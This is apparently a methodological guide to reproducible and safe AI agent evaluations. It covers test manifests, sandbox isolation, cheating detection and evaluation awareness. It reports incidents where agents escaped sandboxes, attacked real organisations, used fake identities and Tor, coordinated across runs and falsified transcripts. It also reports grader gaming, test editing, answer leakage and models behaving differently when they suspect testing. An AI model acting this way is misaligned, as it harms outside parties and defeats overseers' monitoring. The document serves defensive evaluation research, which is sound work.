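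*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) is a good example of how to report test conditions. It gives the versions of Codex and Docker, the hardware, the number of agents running at once, the dates and the provider's service tier. It also notes that the speed of the remote service can still vary under these settings.

### Replies from outside and the live web

Some tests depend on outside services that the researchers do not control and whose replies are unreliable. Many teams cut off the network for safety, which makes these tests fail every time. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) excludes 17 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems from its scores, nine of them because their tests contact outside services such as httpbin.org and time out offline whatever the model submits. A team can drop such tasks and list them, or run a local substitute for the service, though the substitute will only give the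 replies that its author anticipated.

When tests send agents to live websites, the environment can change between runs. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within a year. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that results can also depend on the agent's location and the time of day. Sites may also block automated visitors. To remove dead tasks, *PersonaTrail* (2026) replays recorded paths through each website and keeps a task if at least three replays reach the expected page. If fewer than three do, a language model given the answer checks whether the task is still possible. This keeps the tasks solvable but cannot restore the pages that earlier agents saw.

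Live tests can still support broad conclusions. *EverydayBench* (2026) ran three agents on the live web twice, 30 days apart, and their ranking did not change. The gaps between the agents were large compared with the changes between runs, so this is weak evidence that rankings of agents with similar scores would also hold.

The alternative is to store the web pages and have the agent search the copies. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a fixed version of it, *BrowseComp-Plus*. They used OpenAI's o3 model to find pages supporting each known answer, downloaded the pages, and had people check that the evidence was complete. They then added misleading pages from related web searches. The fixed version has 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

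A fixed collection of documents lets researchers change one part of the system at a time. When Chen and colleagues replaced a keyword search tool with a modern one based on a language model, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% with the keyword tool and 93.5% when it received all the supporting documents directly. On the live web, a commercial search engine can change without notice, so a second team could mistake an effect of this size for a difference between models.

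The test is more repeatable but somewhat less realistic. It omits about a third of the original questions, including those whose supporting pages could not be downloaded, and the agent searches only a tiny fraction of the web. To test whether the collection's size matters, Chen and colleagues enlarged it to 9.8 million documents, nearly 100 times the original size (their paper says ten times). Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the modern search tool fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. They conclude that the smaller collection gives the same rankings, but they tried the larger one with only two models, both weak.

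Fixed questions also become less useful over time because newer models may already know the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses recent and obscure facts instead. Models without a search tool answer fewer than 2% of its questions, and models with search rank differently than they do on older questions.

A stored collection is therefore better for comparing models or repeating a result, while the live web is better for testing how well an agent handles the web as it is now. A team that uses the live web can save every page its agents open so that others can at least check the grading.

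### A manifest for the invented study

A manifest lists everything a team has held constant, in enough detail for someone else to check. A hypothetical team runs eight containers at a time on a machine with 16 processors and 64 GB of memory, so that the containers never compete for resources. If each run takes ten minutes, the team's study takes about ten and a half hours, compared with under three at Inspect's default of 32 containers.

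The manifest also records the host machine, because the same image can behave differently on another computer. Ding and colleagues found seven archived results that passed in all 42 runs on one machine and failed in all 42 on a second, with the same images and code, but they did not find the cause.

Before paying for any model calls, the second team checks the whole environment in two ways. First, it runs each task's tests on the faulty program, which should fail, and on the reference repair, which should pass. It then regrades the files the first team saved from its 500 runs and compares its verdicts with the first team's. The second check covers solutions that differ from the reference repair.

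| Item | What the first team fixes | How a second team checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A digest for each task's image, with an archived copy | Download the image by digest, or compute the digest of the archived copy |
| Packages | A lock file for each task | List the packages installed in a new container and compare |
| Task files | A digest for each program, test file and set of instructions | Compute the digests again |
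| Reset | A new container for every run, with no shared folders or caches | Confirm that all five runs of a task start with identical files |
| Clock | A start time of noon UTC on 1 March 2026 in every run, after which the clock runs normally | Print the date as the first command of a run |
| Memory and processors | 2 GB reserved and a kill limit of 6 GB, with two processors per container | Read the limits of a running container, and compare the number of containers killed for lack of memory |
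| Time | 30 minutes per run | Compare the lengths of runs and the share that reached the limit |
| Outside replies | No network, and no task that needs one | Run the reference repairs with the network off |
| Scaffold | The versions of Inspect and the agent's code, a lock file for both, and all settings | Compare the first request sent to the model for each task, character by character |
| Host | The processor type and the versions of Linux and Docker | Compare the versions, and investigate any saved files whose verdict changes |

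## Checking that nothing gets out and no answers get in

A manifest can list a sandbox's network as off when it is on. Between July and September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or computers. UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access but set no limits on how they could use it. Anthropic told its agents that they had no internet access when they did. OpenAI blocked direct access but left supposedly isolated agents connected to a shared service that could reach the internet. All three had turned off some of the safeguards that released models have, to measure the models' full abilities.

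### Internet access without limits

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, with seven models, that compared two cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practising attacks). The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out. They had open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. UK AISI didn't instruct them to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people. Until then, it had not been clear to the institute that models trained to behave well needed such rules.

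Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

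These counts are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Starting every run in a clean sandbox can't prevent this if agents can leave things for one another on the internet.

On 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the agents had been active for up to three days, and UK AISI had not been monitoring the runs in real time. The institute also found that faulty instructions in some runs had led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. This doesn't fully explain their behaviour, since some agents with correct instructions behaved in the same way.

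The institute is now adding the network controls its other evaluations already had, which allow only chosen connections. It is also introducing live monitoring that can block an action, and a check that each task can be solved as intended. Researchers will have to justify internet access for each test.

### Simulations connected to the internet

Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests, in which an agent breaks into a machine to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Another company, Irregular, had built the test environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. It did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

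Other parts of the design made the error worse. The instructions didn't say where Claude could look for the flag, and one fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations. How far the models believed these systems were simulated is a separate question, relevant to how models behave when they think they are being tested.

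Nobody noticed the problem for months. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and the earliest case it initially found dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the fault sooner.

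A review can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs but missed an incident from January, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

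Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape it, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to seal their sandboxes by default and verify the seal before every evaluation.

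### Isolated agents with a shared service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can exploit software vulnerabilities. Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. Agents sometimes needed software packages, so OpenAI let the containers contact Artifactory, an internal service that could fetch packages from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, many containers shared a login for this service, which also had security flaws that nobody knew about.

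The service connected the runs to the internet and to one another. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. This harmed Hugging Face, and it also meant that a score from one of these runs no longer measured what a single agent could do on its own.

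OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The package service failed on 4 July under load from the agents. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, before the people leading the response understood the significance of the messages. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and connected the break-in to its own agents the next day.

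OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June the on-call team did not act on an alert. When one of the most severe alerts is raised, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

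The company has also removed Artifactory from the environment where it runs these tests, moved the agents into small virtual machines and added two independent layers of network control. If one layer fails, the other should still work.

Tasks that the agents could not solve contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some may be impossible because the vulnerability named in the task can't be exploited in the required way. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude also turned to real systems after failing to reach its simulated target.

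### Answers within the agent's reach

The agents in the OpenAI incident were looking for ways to pass their test. Agents can often pass a test without breaking out of the sandbox, because the answer is already available or the grader accepts something other than a correct answer.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. The first, task validity, requires that an agent succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. A leaked answer violates this condition because an agent can copy it and succeed without that ability. A weak grader violates the second condition, outcome validity, which requires that the grader report success if and only if the agent has succeeded. The paper turns both conditions into a checklist for test designers and adds a third part on reporting.

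Hamin and Edelman (2025) searched old transcripts of tests run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, for runs in which a model had successfully cheated. They found examples of both faults, and they call the two forms of cheating "solution contamination" and "grader gaming".

| Test | How models cheated | Form of cheating | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 capture-the-flag tasks | They found flags or worked solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
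| SWE-bench Verified | They read a newer version of the program that contained the repair | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | They disabled checks or wrote code that worked only for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | They crashed a server without using the specified vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These percentages are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. They are also averages over models that behaved differently. OpenAI's o4-mini produced all five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified, in 1% of its 498 runs. On CVE-Bench, the results depended more on the task than on the model, since several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks.

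Cutting off the internet does not remove answers already in the sandbox. CAISI discovered that a configuration file in one Cybench task contained the flag, and that agents had found it. In SWE-bench Verified, the git history of some programs included later changes, so an agent could look up how the developers had fixed the problem. Both leaks were in files the researchers supplied, so a digest would have confirmed that the files were unchanged without revealing that they contained answers.

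The effect on scores can be much larger than in CAISI's figures. CAISI's *Background* to the study mentions that Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, blocked access to Hugging Face after finding models looking up answers there. The models' performance then fell by about 15%.

In the invented study, a leaked answer could hide the behaviour the team wants to measure. An agent that finds the correct repair in a program's git history has no reason to edit the tests. The team would then record less tampering even though the agent was no more honest. The team therefore removes each program's later git history before building the images.

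### Failed attempts and weak graders

Failed cheating leaves the score unchanged, so researchers have to look for it separately. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models in its Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, and none of the guesses was right. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited the test files, o4-mini most often, in eight cases. None of these edits worked, because the grader restored the original tests before scoring. Restoring the tests is a good defence in a study of ability, but the invented team would count each edit as tampering.

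Published cheating rates also vary so much because some count attempts and others count only successes. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts attempts in cybersecurity tests and reports some by every model examined. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. CAISI's rate of 0.3% for Cybench is compatible with that figure because it counts only successful cheating, and it covers different models and tasks.

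It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. UK AISI saw no clear trend and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability. CAISI cites work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made impossible versions of common tests and found that more capable models generally cheated more often. Impossible tasks can be passed only by cheating, so they may bring out behaviour that solvable tasks do not.

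Test designers can strengthen a grader by keeping its files out of the agent's reach, adding tests that the agent never sees, and repairing faults in the task that allow an unintended solution. CVE-Bench's developers used the checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* to revise their tasks. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that two major fixes prevented cheating and lowered agents' success rates.

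*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the same checklist to agents that try to improve published machine-learning methods. These agents cannot access the final test data, and a separate agent computes their scores with standard code. Another agent then checks each run for attempts to game the evaluation. Trial runs on the original code had shown which shortcuts the design needed to block.

### The case for and against internet access

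The main reason to allow internet access is that real users and attackers have it. In CAISI's tests, agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. They also read documentation and, for some cryptography tasks, consulted a public database of factored numbers. A fully offline test may therefore underestimate what an agent could do in practice.

An open internet connection can let a model look up answers or take harmful actions outside the sandbox. It also makes scores harder to compare. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned from other teams' published transcripts that they were running it without. The test's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access.

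Under CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding tests run fully offline, while cybersecurity tests can install packages and reach a list of approved sites. This seemed a sensible compromise in late 2025, before the OpenAI incident of July 2026, which began with a service for installing packages. Even a connection used only for packages therefore needs the same scrutiny as any other route to the internet.

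Anthropic now allows no access by default in cybersecurity tests, apart from the connection to the model. If an unreleased model needs more, Anthropic works with the outside testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its declared scope. This is a better standard than realism alone, because it also covers whether the testers could control the consequences of giving access.

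The case for internet access is weak for most coding tests, because installing the packages in advance removes the main need for it. The case is stronger for tests of the most an agent could do in a cyberattack. Without outside tools, the agent might get a low score that makes it seem less dangerous than it is, unless the team has copied those tools to the internal network.

### Searching transcripts for cheating

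People who read only a sample of transcripts may miss a rare behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in 0.3% of transcripts, a random sample of 100 has about a 26% chance of containing at least one case. CAISI therefore used language models to read all of its transcripts and had people check what the models found.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the scanner works:

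1. The program gives a reviewer model the transcript and a list of known forms of cheating for that test, with examples of what does and does not count. It also supplies the original score and the intended solution.
2. The reviewer model names any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages.
3. Several reviewer models do this independently, and the program combines their scores. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.
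4. A person checks each case of apparently successful cheating, using the message numbers to find the relevant passage.

The intended solution matters because designers hide flags in many strange places, and an honest solution can look like a shortcut. CAISI's reviewer models became significantly more reliable once they were given it. In early versions, CAISI deliberately made the reviewers too suspicious, for example by having them flag every internet search, so that people could discard the false alarms and refine the rules. Where the reviewer models disagreed, the rules were often unclear.

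Checking the flagged transcripts reveals false alarms but not what the scanner missed. To estimate how much its own scanner overlooked, UK AISI tested it on cheating that people had already identified. The cases people find may be easier to spot than the rest, so UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. It also manually reviews transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes.

The invented team has a better way to test a scanner, because its comparison of the test files already shows which 40 runs involved tampering. Suppose the scanner flags 50 runs, including 38 of the 40. Reading those 50 transcripts would reveal the 12 false alarms but not the two missed runs, which the team can identify from the comparison. Without the comparison, if the team read 100 of the other 450 transcripts at random, it would have only a 40% chance of finding at least one missed run.

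The team can then use the scanner to find behaviour that a file comparison can't detect, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This use needs separate human labels, because a scanner that reliably detects edited tests may be poor at detecting such code.

### What a transcript can hide

A model's own account is weak evidence of whether it cheated. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, the models did not consistently admit it and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In July, Anthropic concluded from Claude's written reasoning that Claude had believed the real systems were simulated. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have relied on the model's statements alone.

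Such reasoning can also mislead a scanner. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its past incidents, those that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the incidents reliably.

The transcript of an agent's actions may be wrong. METR found that agents in the OpenAI incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that the command shown was not the one that had run. All the examples it found were small experiments and easy to recognise. Researchers can check transcripts against network logs and other records made outside the sandbox.

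Large investigations also depend on the judgement of the models that read the transcripts. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days on OpenAI's premises. Its investigators used roughly $400,000 of computing credits and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They caught some of the agents' errors and expect others remain.

### Checks before, during and after a run

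Before the first run, researchers need to test the sandbox's isolation from inside, because a configuration file shows only what they intended. In the invented study, a script in each new container tries to contact several outside addresses, and the run starts only if every attempt fails. The team also lists every service the container can reach and checks what each of those services can reach. For riskier tests, Anthropic recommends having the model itself look for weaknesses and try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Researchers should instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds.

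The team then confirms that each task has a solution. The team's reference repairs already confirm this for the coding tasks. This is also a safety check, as UK AISI found. In an earlier cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt failed because those systems were secure.

Instructions need to state what the agent may and may not do. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since the second sentence becomes false if the isolation fails. Rules can also be too broad. CAISI used to forbid agents on CVE-Bench from looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the program's source code legitimate. It now allows such downloads, forbids looking up exploits,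 and warns agents that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure.

In a study of conduct, a rule against editing tests affects what the result means. An agent that breaks the rule has disobeyed an instruction, while one that edits tests without having been given the rule may have misunderstood the job. The invented team has to decide which case to study and use the same wording in all 500 runs.

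During the runs, a monitor needs a definition of the permitted scope and the ability to stop any run that exceeds it. A named person also needs the authority to stop the whole test. For the invented study, an automatic alert for any attempted outside connection is probably enough, because no legitimate repair requires outside access. The monitor must not stop runs because the model edits the tests, since that is the behaviour the team is trying to observe.

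Afterwards, the team compares the network logs with the transcripts, runs the scanner and has people check the cases it flags. The team also has to decide how to score runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent in a test of ability passes 60 of 100 tasks, six of them by copying answers. Its score is 60% if the team ignores the cheating, 54% if it counts those runs as failures, and 57% if it discards them. CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs when they are rare and counting them as failures when they are common. Discarding them can inflate the score, because agents may be more likely to cheat on tasks they can't otherwise solve.

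Some loopholes are discovered only after a test has been in use for a long time. SWE-bench's maintainers had published the transcripts behind its leaderboard, so when users found the git-history leak, they could assess how much it had affected earlier results.

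## Whether the model behaves differently because it is being tested

A sandbox can pass all these checks and still give a misleading result, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently than it would with a real user. Repeating the test doesn't expose the error, because a second team that uses the same files and instructions gives the model the same cues and will probably get the same misleading rate. In the invented study, every team might measure 8% tampering while the same agent's rate with real users is 15%.

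Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not the model mentions it. A model can also voice suspicion, usually in its written reasoning, and then behave as it would have anyway. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is about models that recognise a test and behave more safely because of it. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may instead act more recklessly, which is one possible interpretation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

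### Measuring recognition

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They measured AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on agent transcripts than on chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, so current models would probably score higher.

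A model that can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked may never consider, during a task, whether it is being tested. Researchers check by searching its written reasoning for suspicion of a test, and developers now publish the rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that the company's staff had given to earlier models. GPT-6 Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed runs and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2.8%. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%.

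How often a model voices awareness of being tested depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra did so in 41.1% of runs in Apollo's own scenarios, and in 50.6% when it reasoned for longest. Rates have also risen between models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices this awareness significantly more than its earlier models.

Counting these statements takes some judgement. OpenAI struggled to tell whether one experimental model thought it was in a test, because the model's reasoning about grading was so elaborate.

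Some researchers look for signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it in its output. They search its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a simple detector called a linear probe for each of six open-weight models. They recorded each model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences within pairs. The probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that average difference. At the best layer of each model, it separated test questions from real chats with an AUC above 0.7.

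At least 93.9% of the outputs from each of these models contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The correlation between the probe's score and voiced awareness never exceeded 0.19. Part of the probe's success may come from differences in topic and style, since the test questions came from an honesty benchmark and the real ones came from ordinary conversations.

Anthropic has compared internal and voiced signs that its model Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card, 6.5% of the turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests showed internal signs only, 0.8% voiced signs only, and 0.3% both. Another 9.4% were unclear. A search of the written reasoning would therefore have missed most of the recognition that Anthropic detected. The internal method also missed most of the turns where the model voiced suspicion.

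### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Comparing runs in which a model voices suspicion of a test with runs in which it doesn't can show only a correlation. *Trilemma* (2026) cross-tabulates suspicion with deception for agents that had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. A detector flagged 140 of 350 agents as suspecting a test. Suspicion was not assigned at random, so any difference in deception could come from the models or situations that tend to provoke suspicion.

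A model's behaviour also varies with what it thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* compares cases where the open-weight model Qwen3-32B reasoned that the user was testing its ability with cases where it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability. This too is a correlation, but it suggests that a single rate of "awareness" can combine opposite tendencies.

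To show that signs of testing change a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary those signs and hold everything else fixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) did this by putting different notes before identical prompts, in six languages and with four models. Compared with a neutral note, a note announcing a scored safety evaluation shifted the paper's behavioural measure by 13.8 on harmful prompts and 3.9 on harmless ones. Two less direct hints of evaluation shifted it by 9.0 and 7.1 on harmful prompts. A note about routine logging shifted it by only 2.5, so being watched doesn't explain most of the effect. The notes caused these differences, but announcing a safety evaluation also reveals what the examiner cares about. A model that infers for itself that it is being tested may react differently.

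Other experiments edit the model's reasoning. In one, researchers tested eight open-weight models on four benchmarks. They inserted a sentence voicing suspicion of being tested about a third of the way through the model's reasoning, then let the model continue. Control runs received an unrelated remark at the same point. The suspicious sentence hardly changed the answers. Inserting it at the very start had more effect, raising the share of noncommittal answers to political questions by 11.3 points. The models may therefore settle on an answer early and voice their suspicion afterwards. Researchers who ran a parallel experiment concluded that awareness does change behaviour, but their causal evidence came from one model on one benchmark.

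Removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning does not necessarily stop the model from recognising the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write Python type hints (optional labels in code) more often in tests than in real use. They regenerated the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A gap in type hints between test and real settings remained, at 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in another. This shows that a model can adjust its behaviour without mentioning the test, though not that ordinary models do so.

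A third approach, steering, adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations while it runs. The type-hint models were trained to behave differently in tests than in real use, so researchers can check whether steering removes this known difference. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* reports that it does. Anthropic has also steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such training. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo writes that the steered model said less often that it was being tested, and that its misaligned behaviour increased. He finds this consistent with awareness restraining the model, but thinks questions about causality remain. The added pattern may affect compliance directly, as well as through the model's belief about being tested.

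Steering can also have opposite effects in different models. In another experiment, steering the model QwQ towards recognising a test raised the share of harmful actions it carried out from 36.2% to 56.3%. With Qwen3, steering away from recognition raised the share from 20.1% to 41.8%. A team therefore can't assume that its result is too favourable to the model, or correct the result with a figure from another study.

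### Cues in the sandbox

A model may recognise a test from cues in the environment or in the task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* concludes that recognition in its scenarios depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the setting was. Removing instructions that asked the model to reflect on its situation eliminated the awareness, even in capable models, and is an easy change to try first.

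The task in the invented study is plausible, since users ask models to fix failing programs every day. The environment has more cues that could reveal the test, partly because of precautions the team took to make the runs safe and repeatable. The team can remove most of these cues and keep the runs repeatable, as long as it prepares the more realistic files once and gives every run the same copy.

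| Cue | How it might appear in the invented study | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names | The user is "test_user" and the program is "example_project" | Use names of the kind found in real projects |
| Empty history | The git record contains one change, made just before the run | Keep the real history up to the fault and remove only what came later |
| Convenient files | The folder holds nothing except the faulty program and its tests | Keep the project's other files, including irrelevant ones |
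| Fake-looking values | A password or file hash has an obvious pattern | Generate values in the correct format |
| Conflicting dates | Some files are newer than the container's fixed clock | Set file dates to match the clock |
| Missing network | Every connection fails without explanation | Mention in the instructions that the machine is offline |

Models can detect signs that they are being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 generated text questioning whether a locked file was a "test/sandbox mechanism" and saying that an invented file hash looked fake.

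### Making tests more realistic

To measure realism, researchers often show a model one test transcript and one real transcript and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test. A rate near 50% means the model can't tell them apart. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats this measure as probably close to an upper bound on awareness, because the question prompts the model to look for signs of a test. Voiced awareness gives a lower bound.

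Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's simulated tests more realistic. Before each message from Petri's auditor model, a copy of the tested model criticised several drafts, the auditor rewrote them, and the copy chose the most realistic one. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8. In coding tests, placing the tested model inside a real coding program such as Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but did not reduce voiced awareness of being tested.

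Ahlqvist and colleagues started from the first message of a real coding session and compared the result with that session. Even then, the best single method stayed below 20% for both Claude models, so a plausible task is not enough to make a simulated environment convincing.

Lim and Neo made much more realistic tests by continuing real coding sessions instead of inventing new ones. They cut each session partway through and had an auditor steer the rest towards a situation they wanted to study. The continued sessions had a win rate of 42%, against 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that an auditor wrote from scratch. In 900 runs, the tested models never said they were being tested and voiced uncertainty about it five times. But the win rates come from only ten source sessions, and the judge read the real opening as well as the simulated ending, which probably helped the continuations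 look real.

OpenAI used a similar method to replay its staff's coding tasks and got a win rate of 42.6%. It considers that figure more informative than the gap in voiced awareness of being tested (9.6% versus 0.76%), because several different models had produced the original sessions.

Measured misbehaviour can rise or fall when tests are made more realistic. In tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic acts that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic versions no longer contained the blunt situations that provoked them. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harmful requests buried in routine work. The content of the tests changed along with their realism, so the score differences don't isolate the effect of a model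 recognising that it is being tested. Google's Gram audits have the same problem. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that those audits found almost no sabotage once the environments were more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave.

### What to do with suspicious runs

Researchers disagree about how far to trust a result when the model voices suspicion in some of the runs that it is being tested. One option is to drop those runs and check whether the conclusion still holds. OpenAI did this with its replayed coding tasks. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer across the tasks in which neither model voiced awareness. The difference therefore does not depend on the runs with voiced awareness, but both models may have recognised the simulation in the remaining runs without saying so.

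The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science instead advises evaluators to report a model's voiced awareness of being tested alongside the results and discuss how it may affect them. This keeps all the data and lets readers judge the effect, but it doesn't show how much they should trust the main figure.

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model often voiced awareness of being tested and Apollo had tested it for only three days. OpenAI's card similarly suggests that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, the test should be treated like one whose questions have leaked into the training data.

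Developers have been more willing to rely on such results. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out that awareness of being tested had lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's deception rates. Anthropic replied that its safety assessment still stood, but that its test scenarios urgently needed to be more realistic.

Much of the disagreement depends on how far suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour, and on what can be inferred when the model voices no suspicion. Experiments that edited models' reasoning suggest that voiced suspicion often makes little difference, which is a reason not to discard a result automatically when a model voices it. But these experiments can't rule out that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test without saying so, so dropping the runs with voiced suspicion doesn't make the remaining runs trustworthy. The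 best default is to report results both with and without voiced suspicion, and to discount more heavily, as Apollo does, claims that a model is safe because it rarely misbehaved.

In simulated cybersecurity tests by UK AISI, Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope and often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. UK AISI notes that the attacks would be notably weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in real situations if it attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be simulated. UK AISI has not yet established whether this was the case.

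### Suspicion in the invented study

Suppose the agent says it suspects it is being tested in 100 of the 500 runs. It edits the task's tests in two of those runs (2%) and in 38 of the other 400 (9.5%). The agent seems to behave better when it suspects an evaluation, but all the tampering occurred on ten tasks, so before concluding this the team has to check which tasks the 100 runs were on.

If only three of the runs in which the agent voiced suspicion were on those ten tasks, it tampered in two of the three (67%), and in 38 of the 47 runs on the same tasks in which it voiced none (81%). With only three runs in the first group, the difference means little. The agent voiced suspicion mostly on tasks where it did not tamper in any run, perhaps because those tasks looked more artificial.

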